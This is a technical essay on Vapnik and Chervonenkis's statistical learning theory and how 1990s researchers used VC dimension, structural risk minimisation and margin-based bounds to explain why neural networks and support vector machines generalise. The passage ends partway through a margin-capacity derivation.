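# Vapnik's statistical learning theory as an explanation of generalisation in neural networks and brains in the late 1990s

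## Generalisation and the origins of Vapnik's theory

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule learned from past cases will hold for new ones. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed its core at a control-engineering institute in Moscow between 1962 and 1974. Their central result is that the greater a learning system's capacity, meaning the range of patterns it could have fitted, the more examples it needs before its fit can be trusted to predict new cases. In the 1990s, after Vapnik had moved to the United States, many researchers used this result to explain why artificial neural networks predict well. Some of them, especially Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT, applied the same mathematics to learning in the brain.

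### Learning from examples

The theory deals mainly with learning from labelled examples, which pair an input with its correct answer, such as a scanned digit with its name or an email with the label "spam" or "not spam". From these pairs the system picks a rule for labelling inputs. The rule's training error is the share of these examples that it labels wrongly, and its test error is the share it labels wrongly among examples held back from learning. A system generalises when it performs well on new cases from the same source as its training examples.

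Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* that the standard theory assumes one fixed probability distribution produces every example, old or new, independently of the others. The theory assumes nothing about the distribution's form. Handwritten digits from many different people fit the assumption of a fixed source well enough, but drug discovery violates it, because chemists choose which compounds to test by hand, and those compounds may not resemble the rest.

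Low training error is easy to get and is not enough to show that a rule will work on new cases. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf imagine a physicist who measures the force needed to drag objects of different weights across a rough surface. The measurements lie almost on a straight line. A wiggly curve could pass through every one of them, but the physicist will trust the line and attribute its small misses to the instruments. A rule overfits when it follows the accidents of its training examples and does worse on new cases as a result. It underfits when it is too inflexible to follow the real pattern, as happens if someone fits only straight lines and so concludes that every law of nature is linear.

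### More weights than examples

The neural networks in this debate were small. A typical one had inputs, a single layer of "hidden" units, and an output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the results and passes the sum through an S-shaped function that flattens large values. Backpropagation, the usual training method, calculates how the error at the output depends on each weight, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Practitioners often added weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Many also used early stopping, ending the training when the error on held-back examples stopped falling.

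People who had fitted curves to data expected a network with more weights than examples to generalise badly. In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles contrasted this expectation with the surprising behaviour of networks. To illustrate the expectation, they fitted polynomials to 21 points from y = sin(x/3), at whole-number values of x from 0 to 20, with random noise of up to 0.25 added in either direction. The order 2 polynomial was too inflexible, and order 10 worked well. The order 20 polynomial, which has 21 coefficients, matched the 21 training points closely but was inaccurate between them.

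They trained networks on the same points. A network with one hidden unit (4 weights) underfitted, but networks with two units (7 weights), ten units (31 weights) and fifty units (151 weights) all did well. The largest had about seven weights for every data point, and would have done very badly if networks behaved like the polynomials.

The toy curve matters mainly because practitioners had been reporting similar things for years. Martin and Pittman (1989), in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, trained networks on digits from bank checks and on letters that people had printed with a stylus. Error rates were 4–5%, and the number of connections made surprisingly little difference. Their training sets were large, so this was evidence that extra capacity did little harm, not evidence about networks with more weights than examples. Still, they concluded that the results "raise doubts"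 about whether theories that predict generalisation from capacity had much to do with backpropagation. By 1996 Peter Bartlett, a learning theorist at the Australian National University, treated the stronger observation as common knowledge. He wrote in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* that networks often succeed with considerably fewer training examples than weights, and that the existing bounds looked loose.

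### What a class of rules can fit

Vapnik's approach starts from the hypothesis class, the set of all functions that a learning system could learn. A network's class contains one function for every setting of its weights. A much simpler class contains every straight line in the plane, each with one side marked plus and the other minus.

A class of functions *shatters* a set of points if it can produce every labelling of them. Straight lines shatter any three points that are not in a row, because for each of the 2³ = 8 ways to label the points plus or minus, some line puts all the pluses on one side and all the minuses on the other. Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. If three or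 more points lie in a row, no line separates a middle point from its neighbours on both sides.

The VC dimension of a class of functions, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can shatter. It is 3 for lines in the plane and n + 1 for flat boundaries in n-dimensional space. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, lists this general result among many other cases. The richness that VC dimension measures is generally called capacity. Vapnik said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Vladimir Vapnik* that "diversity" might have been a better name, since a class can hold infinitely many functions that differ very little.

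The VC dimension matters because of what happens when the number of points exceeds it. By a formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965, lines can label l points in the plane in at most l² − l + 2 ways. *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015) reproduces the formula.

| Points | Possible labellings | Labellings that a line can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
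| 10 | 1,024 | 92 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 382 |

A line can separate twenty points under fewer than one in 2,700 of their possible labellings, so it is striking when a line fits the actual labels. A class that shatters the twenty points can fit every possible labelling, so its success with the actual labels is no evidence that it will label a twenty-first point correctly.

A class's capacity can differ from its number of adjustable parameters, although the two agree for lines. In his lecture slides, *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, Vapnik gives the example of sin(ax), whose single parameter, a, sets how fast the wave oscillates. Suppose a point x is labelled plus where sin(ax) is positive and minus where it is negative. With a = π, the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 are all plus. Adding 10π to a turns 0.1 into a minus, adding 100π does the same for 0.01, and adding 1,000π does it for 0.001.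 Each change leaves the other two labels alone, so a = 101π makes only 0.01 a minus. The same method extends to any number of points, so this one-parameter class has infinite VC dimension. Vapnik also lists the opposite case, a class whose VC dimension is smaller than its number of parameters. That possibility offered some hope that the theory could accommodate large networks.

Vapnik states the theory most boldly in the same slides, where he says that "two and only two factors" decide generalisation: how well the chosen function fits the data, and the capacity of the class it came from. He holds that generalisation is impossible if the class has infinite VC dimension.

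Learning with an infinite VC dimension is impossible only if the number of examples needed must be fixed in advance. Blumer and colleagues show that a fixed number can be enough for every target in the class and every source of data if and only if the VC dimension is finite. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe a method that learns without meeting this requirement. The nearest-neighbour method labels a new case by a vote among the most similar training examples, and its VC dimension is infinite. Yet the statistician Charles Stone proved in 1977 that its error approaches the lowest achievable for every source of data, if the number of voters grows slowly enough as examples accumulate. An infinite VC dimension therefore rules out a guarantee that a fixed number of examples will always be enough, but it does not determine how well a system will do on the data it actually meets.

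### From Moscow to Bell Labs

Vapnik and Chervonenkis began working together in autumn 1962, in Aleksandr Lerner's laboratory at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control. Gammerman and Vovk report that the institute's director, Vadim Trapeznikov, liked to set laboratories against each other and let Lerner's group work on pattern recognition to compete with Mark Aizerman's group.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis began with a question about teaching that did not involve probability. A teacher labels examples using one of N known rules, and they asked how few examples could identify that rule. They hoped the number would be near the logarithm of N, as in puzzles about finding a counterfeit coin with a balance, but a simple case showed that it can be much larger. Suppose there are N − 1 objects, each of N − 1 rules picks out a different one, and the remaining rule picks out none. If the teacher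 uses that last rule, each example eliminates at most one rival, so the learner has to see every object.

In March 1963 they changed the question. Chance would now supply the examples, and the learner would only have to find a rule that was nearly right. Chervonenkis set out the argument in recollections that Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman (2015), in *Measures of Complexity*, published. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction κ of cases. The chance that a given bad rule gets l independent examples all correct is at most (1 − κ)ˡ. With N rules on the list, the chance that at least one bad rule survives is at most N(1 − κ)ˡ. To push this below some small number η, it is enough to have

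l ≥ (ln N + ln(1/η)) / κ.

The number of examples needed again grew with the logarithm of the number of rules. With a million rules, a tolerated error of 5% and a 1% risk of failure, 369 examples are enough, whatever distribution the data come from.

Colleagues objected to the factor N, the number of rules on the list. They said that any single bad rule has a chance of at most (1 − κ)ˡ of passing the test, so the same must be true of whichever rule the learner picks. Chervonenkis argued about this with the mathematician Yakov Khurgin in the summer of 1965. Chervonenkis replied that you are unlikely to meet someone with syphilis at random in Moscow but much more likely to meet one at a venereal clinic, and that looking for the best rule is like going to the clinic. He was right, because a rule chosen for fitting the data is no longer a random member of the list.

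This covered only finite lists of rules, and there are infinitely many lines. In July 1966 Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around the problem by counting labellings instead of rules. Lines can label twenty points in at most 382 ways. They showed that a class is learnable if this count grows no faster than some power of the number of examples. They began to suspect that the count either doubles with every new point for ever or eventually grows only as a power. Vapnik thought a proof would be very difficult, but Chervonenkis had one two months later. The number of points up to which the count keeps doubling is now called the VC dimension.

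The journal of the Soviet Academy passed Vapnik and Chervonenkis's note to Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave it to Boris Gnedenko, and Gnedenko told them that their work was not statistics. Trapeznikov eventually sponsored the note, which appeared under "Cybernetics" instead of "Probability theory". *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1968) was three pages long. Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013) calls it the true beginning of the field and points out that its introduction already mentions learning algorithms. Full proofs followed in 1971. A 1974 book introduced the word "capacity" and structural risk minimisation, Vapnik's rule of choosing the class with the lowest bound on test error from nested classes of growing capacity. The book also described a linear forerunner of the support vector machine.

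Western mathematicians noticed the theory early. Richard Dudley of MIT reviewed the 1968 note enthusiastically the following year. He later coined the abbreviation "VC", and Michael Steele coined the term "shattered", as Bottou (2011) established by writing to both for *About the origins of the VC lemma*. Computer scientists took up the theory in 1986, when Blumer and colleagues combined the Moscow results with Leslie Valiant's new model of learning in a conference paper. They published an expanded journal version in 1989. That same year, Baum and Haussler (1989) applied the theory to neural networks in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, and Yaser Abu-Mostafa's review *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989) presented it as the key to the problem of generalisation.

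Vapnik joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1990. He recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people in America did not know the theory when he arrived. That may be true of many of the people he met, but papers from the previous four years show that others knew it well.

### Guarantee, prediction and cause

A claim that Vapnik's theory explains generalisation can mean several different things, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

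It can mean that the theory supplies a guarantee, which is a proved upper limit on test error that holds with a stated probability. The 369 examples above are of this kind. Experiments cannot refute such a result, but they can show that its assumptions fail, for instance because the examples are not independent. A guarantee can also be true but useless, such as a proof that a network errs on at most 130% of new cases. Because the guarantee must cover the worst possible source of data, the error on an ordinary source may be far below the limit.

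Explanation can mean a quantitative prediction that can be compared with measurements. Baum and Haussler dropped the constants and logarithms from their bounds and guessed that the number of examples needed is about the number of weights divided by the acceptable error. For 90% accuracy, a network would need about ten examples per weight. They added that the engineer Bernard Widrow already used this rule of thumb and that it "appears to work fairly well in practice". For the 151-weight network of Caruana and colleagues, the rule gives about 1,500 examples, but they used 21. The comparison is rough because the rule concerns classification and their task was curve fitting, but the gap is large. A miss on this scale would count against the prediction but not the underlying theorem, which concerns the number of examples needed in the worst case.

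Explaining generalisation can also mean identifying what caused a particular system to succeed, the feature without which it would have done worse. The natural test is to change that feature and see what happens. Caruana and colleagues ran one such comparison on a second curve. They kept the network and the data but replaced backpropagation with conjugate gradient, a faster training method, which reached a lower training error but overfitted significantly. Both methods search the same hypothesis class, so the network's VC dimension cannot account for the difference. They suggested that backpropagation did better because it starts from small weights and so reaches simple functions before complicated ones.

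Theorists often proved that networks would generalise under certain conditions, then claimed that those conditions explained why they did. That claim needs separate evidence. Bartlett proved a bound that depends on the size of the weights instead of their number, and cautiously called it a "plausible explanation" of how networks perform. The explanation applies if networks in real use have small weights and small training error, which takes measurement to establish, not a theorem. Caruana and colleagues examined the weights and found that backpropagation typically left them smaller than conjugate gradient did. This fits Bartlett's account but does not show that the small weights produced the better predictions.

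## Bounds from VC dimension applied to neural networks

Chervonenkis's argument of 1963 covered a finite list of rules and a learner that makes no mistakes on its examples. A neural network usually meets neither condition, since its weights can take infinitely many values and it often gets some training examples wrong. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's general bound allows for both. Its guarantee is valid, but for networks it requires far more examples than practitioners were using.

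### From one rule to infinitely many

In this section, "test error" means the share of mistakes over the whole source of data, which a held-back sample only estimates. The derivation starts with a single rule, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Its mistakes on m independent examples behave like the heads in m tosses of a biased coin, so its training error is unlikely to be far from its test error. By a standard inequality due to Chernoff and Hoeffding, the chance that the two differ by ε or more is at most

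2 exp(−2mε²).

With 10,000 examples, a gap of two percentage points or more has a chance of at most about 1 in 1,500.

This does not cover a rule that the learner picks after seeing the data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an extreme case. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is minus below 0.5 and plus at 0.5 and above. A learner memorises the label of every training input and answers "plus" to everything else. Its training error is zero and its test error is 50%, however many examples it has seen.

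For a list of N rules, we can add the probabilities for each rule, as in Chervonenkis's argument, so the probability that at least one has a gap of ε or more is at most 2N exp(−2mε²). The rule the learner picks is on the list, so the same bound applies to it.

With infinitely many rules the sum is infinite, so Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted labellings instead. They imagined a second sample of m examples from the same source, usually called the ghost sample because nobody has to collect it. If a rule's training error is far from its test error, its error on the ghost sample will probably be near its test error, and therefore far from its training error. So the chance that some rule's training and test errors differ by ε is at most twice the chance that some rule's errors on the two samples differ by ε/2 (as long as mε² is at least 2). Comparing the two samples involves only their 2m points,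 whereas the test error depends on how a rule behaves everywhere. Rules that agree on all 2m points can be counted as one, and even an infinite class can label those points in only finitely many ways.

The number that replaces N is therefore the growth function G, evaluated at 2m. G(m) is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on any m points. If it doubled with every new point, it would outrun the shrinking exponential and the guarantee would be worthless. Sauer's lemma, which several mathematicians proved independently, rules this out for a class of finite VC dimension h. Once m is at least h,

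G(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,h) ≤ (em/h)ʰ,

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m, and e is about 2.718. The right-hand side is a fixed power of m, so with enough examples the exponential wins.

For most classes, the lemma's limit is higher than the number of labellings the class can produce. Lines in the plane, which have VC dimension 3, produce at most 382 labellings of twenty points, while the lemma allows 1,351. But no smaller limit would hold for every class with VC dimension h because, as Maass points out in *Perspectives of Current Research about the Complexity of Learning on Neural Nets*, the class of all labellings that mark at most h points as plus reaches the limit exactly.

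Vapnik (2000), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, puts these steps together with good constants. The chance that any rule in the class has a gap above ε is at most 4G(2m) exp(−mε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ, solving for ε and applying Sauer's lemma gives the VC bound:

test error ≤ training error + √[(h(ln(2m/h) + 1) − ln(δ/4)) / m].

Here m is the number of training examples, h is the VC dimension of the class, ln is the natural logarithm, and δ is the probability the user accepts that the bound fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for every rule in the class at once, so it applies equally whether training finds the rule with the lowest training error or uses backpropagation that gets stuck before reaching it.

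Vapnik recalls that the term in the exponent improved from ε²/8 in 1968 to ε²/4 in 1979, and that Léon Bottou produced a proof with ε² in 1991. The difference matters in practice because the 1968 constant makes the added term almost three times as large as Bottou's does.

### The bound in numbers

With m = 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and h = 200, the term added to the training error is √((200(ln(20,000/200) + 1) − ln(0.0125))/10,000), or about 0.34. A network from this class with a training error of 5% therefore has a test error of at most 39%. With h = 10,000, the added term is about 1.30, so the bound is vacuous, meaning true but useless.

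Almost all of the added term comes from capacity. Cutting the accepted risk of failure from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10,000 changes the figure for h = 200 only in the third decimal place.

Vapnik also gives a second form of the bound, which uses the fact that a rule's observed error varies less from sample to sample when the rule seldom errs. When the training error is zero, this form limits the test error to four times the quantity under the square root.

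| VC dimension h | Examples per unit of h | Added term | Second form, at zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.63 | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.30 | 6.77 |

The second form gives a much tighter bound when examples are plentiful, but a looser one when they are scarce. With 10,000 examples, once h passes about 540, neither form guarantees an error below the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels, even if the network fits its training data perfectly. This threshold is roughly 19 examples per unit of VC dimension. Vapnik calls a sample "small" when the ratio is below about 20, so his small samples are almost exactly those for which the bound is no better than random guessing.

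### Structural risk minimisation

Vapnik's remedy for small samples was to let the designer adjust capacity. In structural risk minimisation, the learner finds the rule with the lowest training error in each of a series of nested classes, adds the term for that class's VC dimension, and keeps the rule with the lowest total. Suppose three classes with VC dimensions of 50, 200 and 1,000 reach training errors of 25%, 5% and 1% on 10,000 examples. The resulting bounds are about 44%, 39% and 64%, so the learner chooses the middle class, although the largest one fits the training data best.

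For neural networks, Vapnik suggests building such a sequence by adding hidden units, blurring the input less and less, or raising a limit on the sum of the squared weights. Minimising error under this limit is equivalent to weight decay, which minimises error plus a penalty on large weights.

Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues (1992), in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, tried this at Bell Labs on handwritten digits, with 600 images for training and 600 for testing. They used linear classifiers, for which they could work out the mathematics exactly. Their analysis depends on how fast the squared error rises as the weights move away from their best values. The data determine the weights closely in directions where the error rises steeply, but in directions where it hardly rises, the weights can fit chance features of the sample.

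Weight decay of strength γ multiplies the weights along a direction of curvature λ by λ/(λ + γ). This leaves weights along steep directions almost unchanged and shrinks those along flat directions towards zero. Pruning weights that contribute little, or discarding the input directions along which the images vary least, removes much the same flat directions entirely. Guyon and colleagues summed the factors λ/(λ + γ) and treated the total as the classifier's effective capacity. They noted that early stopping has a similar effect to weight decay if training starts from small weights.

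The plain classifer had 257 weights, one for each of the 256 pixels and one constant. The best strength of weight decay cut its effective capacity to about a third of that and its test error from 12.7% to 6.3%. Guyon and colleagues then added products of pairs of pixels as inputs, which raised the number of weights to 66,049 (counting most products twice), or about 110 for each training example. With weight decay and some blurring of the images, the test error fell to 0.8%, or about five test images. They put the effective capacity at the best settings at only 196, and concluded that capacities calculated from the architecture alone give "overly pessimistic upper bounds".

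The digit results are good evidence that weight decay helps, but weaker evidence for the VC bound, because effective capacity is not VC dimension. Halving all the weights of a linear threshold classifier changes none of its labels, so limiting their size rules out no labelling and leaves the VC dimension at 257. Guyon and colleagues also calculated the curvatures from the training images, whereas the theorem requires the classes to be fixed before the data arrive. Even if the effective capacity of 196 is used in the formula, the added term for 600 examples is about 0.96, while the classifier's error rate was about 1%.

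Even with almost no weight decay, the large classifier had a test error of 3.3%, lower than the 4.3% of the best linear classifier. This result is hard to reconcile with any simple account based on counting weights.

When Guyon and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay on the plain classifier, the bound and the test error were lowest at the same setting. The bound was therefore useful for choosing a setting on these data. But they had to rescale it to fit both curves on one graph, and its actual value was almost no guide to how many errors to expect.

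### How many examples a network needs

Applying the bound to a network requires the network's VC dimension. For networks of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, a counting argument that Maass sets out gives an upper limit. A unit with k inputs can label m points in at most mᵏ⁺¹ + 1 ways. Multiplying over all the units shows that a network with W weights can produce at most m²ᵂ labellings. To shatter m points, the network must produce all 2ᵐ possible labellings, and it cannot do so once m exceeds some multiple of W log W. For 1,000 weights, this crude count puts the VC dimension below 30,000.

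Baum and Haussler used a count of this kind to derive sample sizes for a network with N threshold units and W weights, given a tolerated error of ε. If the number of training examples is at least of order (W/ε) log(N/ε), and the network gets all but a fraction ε/2 of them right, it will almost certainly get all but a fraction ε of new cases right. They also proved a lower bound for fully connected networks with one hidden layer. With fewer than some multiple of W/ε examples, every learning method will fail a fixed fraction of the time on some source of data. They based their rule of thumb of W/ε examples on these two results.

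The upper limit assumes that training fits the examples, which can itself be difficult. Maass cites a proof by Blum and Rivest that, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient method can always find suitable weights, even for a network of three units.

Maass proved that some threshold networks with two hidden layers have a VC dimension of order W log W, where W is the number of weights, so the average weight contributes more capacity in a large network than in a small one. Many researchers had suspected that the logarithm in the upper bound was an artefact of the proof and that a network's VC dimension could not exceed the sum of its units' VC dimensions, which is about W. Maass read his result as mathematical evidence that a network of neuron-like elements is "more than just the sum of its components".

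Backpropagation needs smooth units, for which the theory gave weaker results. An S-shaped curve does not guarantee finite capacity. Eduardo Sontag constructed a smooth, steadily rising S-curve with a faint ripple and showed that a network with just two such hidden units has infinite VC dimension. For the standard sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), Macintyre and Sontag used a result from mathematical logic to prove that the VC dimension is finite, but their proof gave no usable bound. Goldberg and Jerrum obtained an upper bound of order W² for units built from pieces of polynomials, and Bartlett and Williamson obtained one of order W log(WK) for a single layer of sigmoid units whose inputs are whole numbers between −K and K. Maass's lower bound of order W log W also holds for sigmoid networks, so switching to smooth units did not lower it.

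Turmon and Fine (1994), in *Sample Size Requirements For Feedforward Neural Networks*, calculated how many training examples Vapnik's bound requires for a small network, using the version that Baum and Haussler had introduced to neural network researchers. For a VC dimension of 50 and a gap of at most 0.1 between training and test error, it requires (4 × 50/0.1²) × ln(3/0.1), or about 68,000 examples. They wrote that this "disagrees by orders of magnitude" with the experience of people who train such networks. They gave no measurements of that experience, but other ways of calculating the figure show how loose it is.

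| Basis for the estimate (VC dimension 50, accuracy 0.1) | Examples |
|---|---|
| Bound quoted by Turmon and Fine, any training error | 68,000 |
| VC bound with the 1991 constant, δ = 0.05 | 43,000 |
| Bound that applies only if training error is zero | 14,000 |
| Turmon and Fine's own estimate, zero training error | 2,700 |
| Baum and Haussler's rule of thumb, for 50 weights | 500 |

Networks with nearly equal weights make nearly the same mistakes, so when one has a misleadingly low training error, its neighbours usually do too. Adding up their separate chances of failure therefore counts the same failure many times. Turmon and Fine instead estimated the size of these clumps of similar networks and counted each clump once. In simulations of a single threshold unit with evenly spread inputs, their method reduces the figure of 14,000 examples by about four-fifths, though the result is an approximation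 and not a guarantee.

### Vapnik's judgement of neural networks

In his 1995 book, and again in its second edition, Vapnik describes neural networks as machines whose designer fixes the capacity in advance by choosing an architecture, so that training only reduces the error on the examples. Support vector machines instead hold the training error fixed and reduce the capacity term.

Vapnik had three complaints about backpropagation. The error has many local minima, so the result depends on the starting weights. Training is slow, and users have to set the steepness of the sigmoid by rules of thumb. Vapnik concluded that networks "are not well-controlled learning machines", but conceded that they give good results in many applications. These complaints are about the difficulty of training. They don't show that large networks generalise badly, which a reader of the VC bound might have expected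 Vapnik to argue.

Vapnik is harsher in the book's historical introduction, where he claims that almost ten years of work on networks "did not substantially advance the understanding of the essence of learning processes", and that experiments with them had revealed no interesting new phenomena. He regards overfitting as a problem already familiar from ill-posed equations, in which a tiny error in the data can produce a huge error in the solution. The remedy, regularisation, came from the same field.

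This dismissal was too quick. Practitioners had been reporting for years that large networks overfitted less than expected, and the VC bound does not explain why.

Vapnik was also unenthusiastic about using the brain as a guide. In the introduction, he regretted that researchers in the 1980s had shifted their aim from finding the best way to infer from small samples to modelling how the brain generalises. He granted that how humans learn is very interesting, but said that studying birds had not been much use for building the aeroplane.

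### The worst-case objection

A common criticism of the VC bound is that it describes the worst case. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain that the bound has to hold for the worst rule in the class, which sensible training methods do not try to select, and for the worst source of data, which may be a mathematical oddity that no one will encounter. On this view, the gap between 68,000 examples and ordinary practice is unsurprising and reveals little about networks.

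Defenders of the theory can reply that the worst case exists. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved that, for every learning method, some source of data requires at least a constant multiple of h/ε examples. Maass describes this lower bound as almost matching the upper bound.

A simple source of this kind draws its examples from h points that the class shatters. One point has probability 1 − 4ε, and the other h − 1 share the remaining 4ε. Coin tosses decide the labels of these rare points, and the class can fit any outcome because it shatters the set. A learner can only guess the label of a rare point it has not seen, and on average half of its guesses will be wrong. To bring its expected error down to ε, it must have seen about half of the rare points. Each example has only a 4ε chance of being a rare point, so this takes at least (h − 1)/(8ε) examples. No learning method can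 avoid this, because the labels of the points already seen carry no information about the rest.

The worst case can also arise with ordinary data. Turmon and Fine considered a single threshold unit with VC dimension h and data from overlapping bell-shaped clouds. They found that the unit needs at least h/(280ε²) examples before its test error is likely to come within 2ε of the best achievable. The number of examples needed can therefore grow in proportion to VC dimension and to 1/ε².

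These lower limits confirm how the required number of examples grows, up to a logarithmic factor, but they don't pin down the number itself. For a VC dimension of 50 and an accuracy of 0.1, the source with rare points requires at least 61 examples, while the upper bound is 14,000. The overlapping clouds require at least 18, while the upper bound is 68,000.

The reply also leaves the main puzzle unsolved. Baum and Haussler's lower limit on the number of examples applies to every learning method, including backpropagation. If a network predicts well from far fewer examples, its data cannot be the worst case, and part of the explanation must be how well the data suit the network and its training. VC dimension omits this fit by design, since it depends only on the class of functions.

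Vapnik accepted that a sharper bound would have to use information about the distribution the data came from, but said nobody had found a general way to calculate such a bound. Physicists working on learning assumed a particular distribution and calculated the typical error instead of the worst case. Bartlett's bound, which was based on the size of the weights, still held for every distribution.

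## Bounds from margins and small weights

VC dimension counts every labelling a classifier can achieve, however small the margin. In the 1990s, researchers developed two approaches that counted only labellings achieved by a wide margin. Vapnik and colleagues at Bell Labs built the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, and Bartlett proved a bound for neural networks with small weights. Both approaches gave a reason why a classifier with far more weights than examples might still generalise.

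### The widest gap

A linear classifier computes a score, w·x + b, where x is the list of input numbers, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. The dot product w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The classifier labels x plus if the score is positive and minus if it is negative. The boundary, where the score is zero, is a line in the plane and a "hyperplane" in higher dimensions. If one hyperplane separates the training examples, infinitely many usually do, and the SVM picks the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side.

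Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it was, so the designer can choose a scale on which the nearest examples score exactly +1 or −1. Their distance from the boundary, the margin γ, is then 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The widest margin therefore goes with the smallest weights, and the training problem is to

minimise ½‖w‖², subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

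where the label yᵢ is +1 or −1. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, stressed that this problem has no local minima, which were one of Vapnik's complaints about backpropagation. They also warned that nothing guarantees that the widest margin gives the best generalisation.

The standard solution gives each example a multiplier αᵢ, which is zero or positive. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, pictures αᵢ as the force with which the example pushes on the boundary. At the solution the forces balance, and

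w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

Any correctly classified example with a score above +1 or below −1 has a multiplier of zero. The examples with positive multipliers are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary.

In an example with six points in the plane, the nearest two with opposite labels are (2, 2) and (0, 0). They are 2.83 apart, so no boundary between them can be more than 1.41 from both. The line x₁ + x₂ = 2, with w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = −1, is 1.41 from each.

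| Example | Label | Score | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | plus | +1 | 0.25 |
| (4, 3) | plus | +2.5 | 0 |
| (2, 5) | plus | +2.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | minus | −1 | 0.25 |
| (−1, 0) | minus | −1.5 | 0 |
| (1, −3) | minus | −2 | 0 |

Moving the point (4, 3) to (40, 3), or deleting it, doesn't change the boundary or the margin. Moving (2, 2) to (1, 1) shifts the boundary to x₁ + x₂ = 1 and halves the margin.

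### Soft margins and kernels

Real classes often overlap, and a single mislabelled example can make separation impossible. In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik (1995) therefore let examples fall short of the required score but penalise the shortfall. Each example gets a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0, and the constraint becomes yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ. In the simplest version, the machine minimises ½‖w‖² + CΣξᵢ, where the user chooses C to set the size of the penalty. An example is on the wrong side only if its slack exceeds 1, so the total slack is an upper limit on the number of training errors. Minimising the number of errors directly is computationally intractable in general. In Burges's mechanical picture, C is the greatest force that any one example can exert.

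The kernel allows the same method to draw curved boundaries. Written in terms of the multipliers, the training problem for separable data is to maximise

Σ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ),

and a new input x gets the score Σ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b. The inputs appear only in dot products. A designer can therefore map them into a much larger "feature space" and separate them there, as long as some shortcut gives the dot products in that space. A kernel K is such a shortcut.

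For inputs with two numbers each, the kernel K(x, z) = (x·z)² is the dot product after mapping (x₁, x₂) to (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²). If x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), then x·z = 5 and K = 25. Mapping both inputs first and then taking the dot product gives 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. A flat boundary in the three-dimensional feature space corresponds to a curve, such as an ellipse, in the original plane. A condition due to the mathematician James Mercer determines which functions are dot products in some feature space.

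The combination came about partly by accident. In *Data Mining History*, Guyon recalls sharing an office with Vapnik, who was promoting the linear algorithm from the 1960s. Bernhard Boser, Guyon's husband, decided to program it in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. Vapnik suggested adding products of the inputs, and Guyon proposed using a kernel instead, as Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer had done in their "potential function" method. Vapnik resisted at first because those three had belonged to the rival team at the Moscow institute.

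With kernels, the feature space could be enormous. For images of 16 × 16 pixels, the kernel (x·z)⁴ corresponds to a space of 183,181,376 dimensions, one for each distinct product of four pixels. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), corresponds to an infinite-dimensional space. Training takes roughly as long as it would without the mapping, because the computer handles only the kernel values.

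A kernel machine computes its score with a kind of neural network, which Cortes and Vapnik drew as two layers. Each hidden unit compares the input with one support vector, and an output unit adds up the weighted results. The user chooses the kernel, and training determines the number of hidden units.

### Why a wide margin limits capacity

The VC bound is too loose to guarantee that such machines generalise. Burges calculated that the fourth-degree kernel above gives a VC dimension of 183,181,377, and that the Gaussian kernel can give an infinite one. If training points lie far apart compared with the width σ, a Gaussian machine can fit any labels. Yet such machines can perform excellently, and Burges asked why.

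The usual answer is that capacity depends on the margin instead of the number of dimensions. Suppose m points lie within distance R of the origin and, for every way of labelling them, some boundary through the origin puts each point on its correct side, at least γ from the boundary. How large can m be?

For any one labelling, let u be the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary. Each yᵢ(u·xᵢ) is at least γ, so adding them up shows that the vector Σ yᵢxᵢ has a length of at least mγ. Now let coin tosses choose the labels. The cross terms cancel on average, so the average squared length of Σ yᵢxᵢ is Σ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most mR². Some labelling must do no better than the average, so m²γ² ≤ mR², and therefore

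m ≤ R²/γ².

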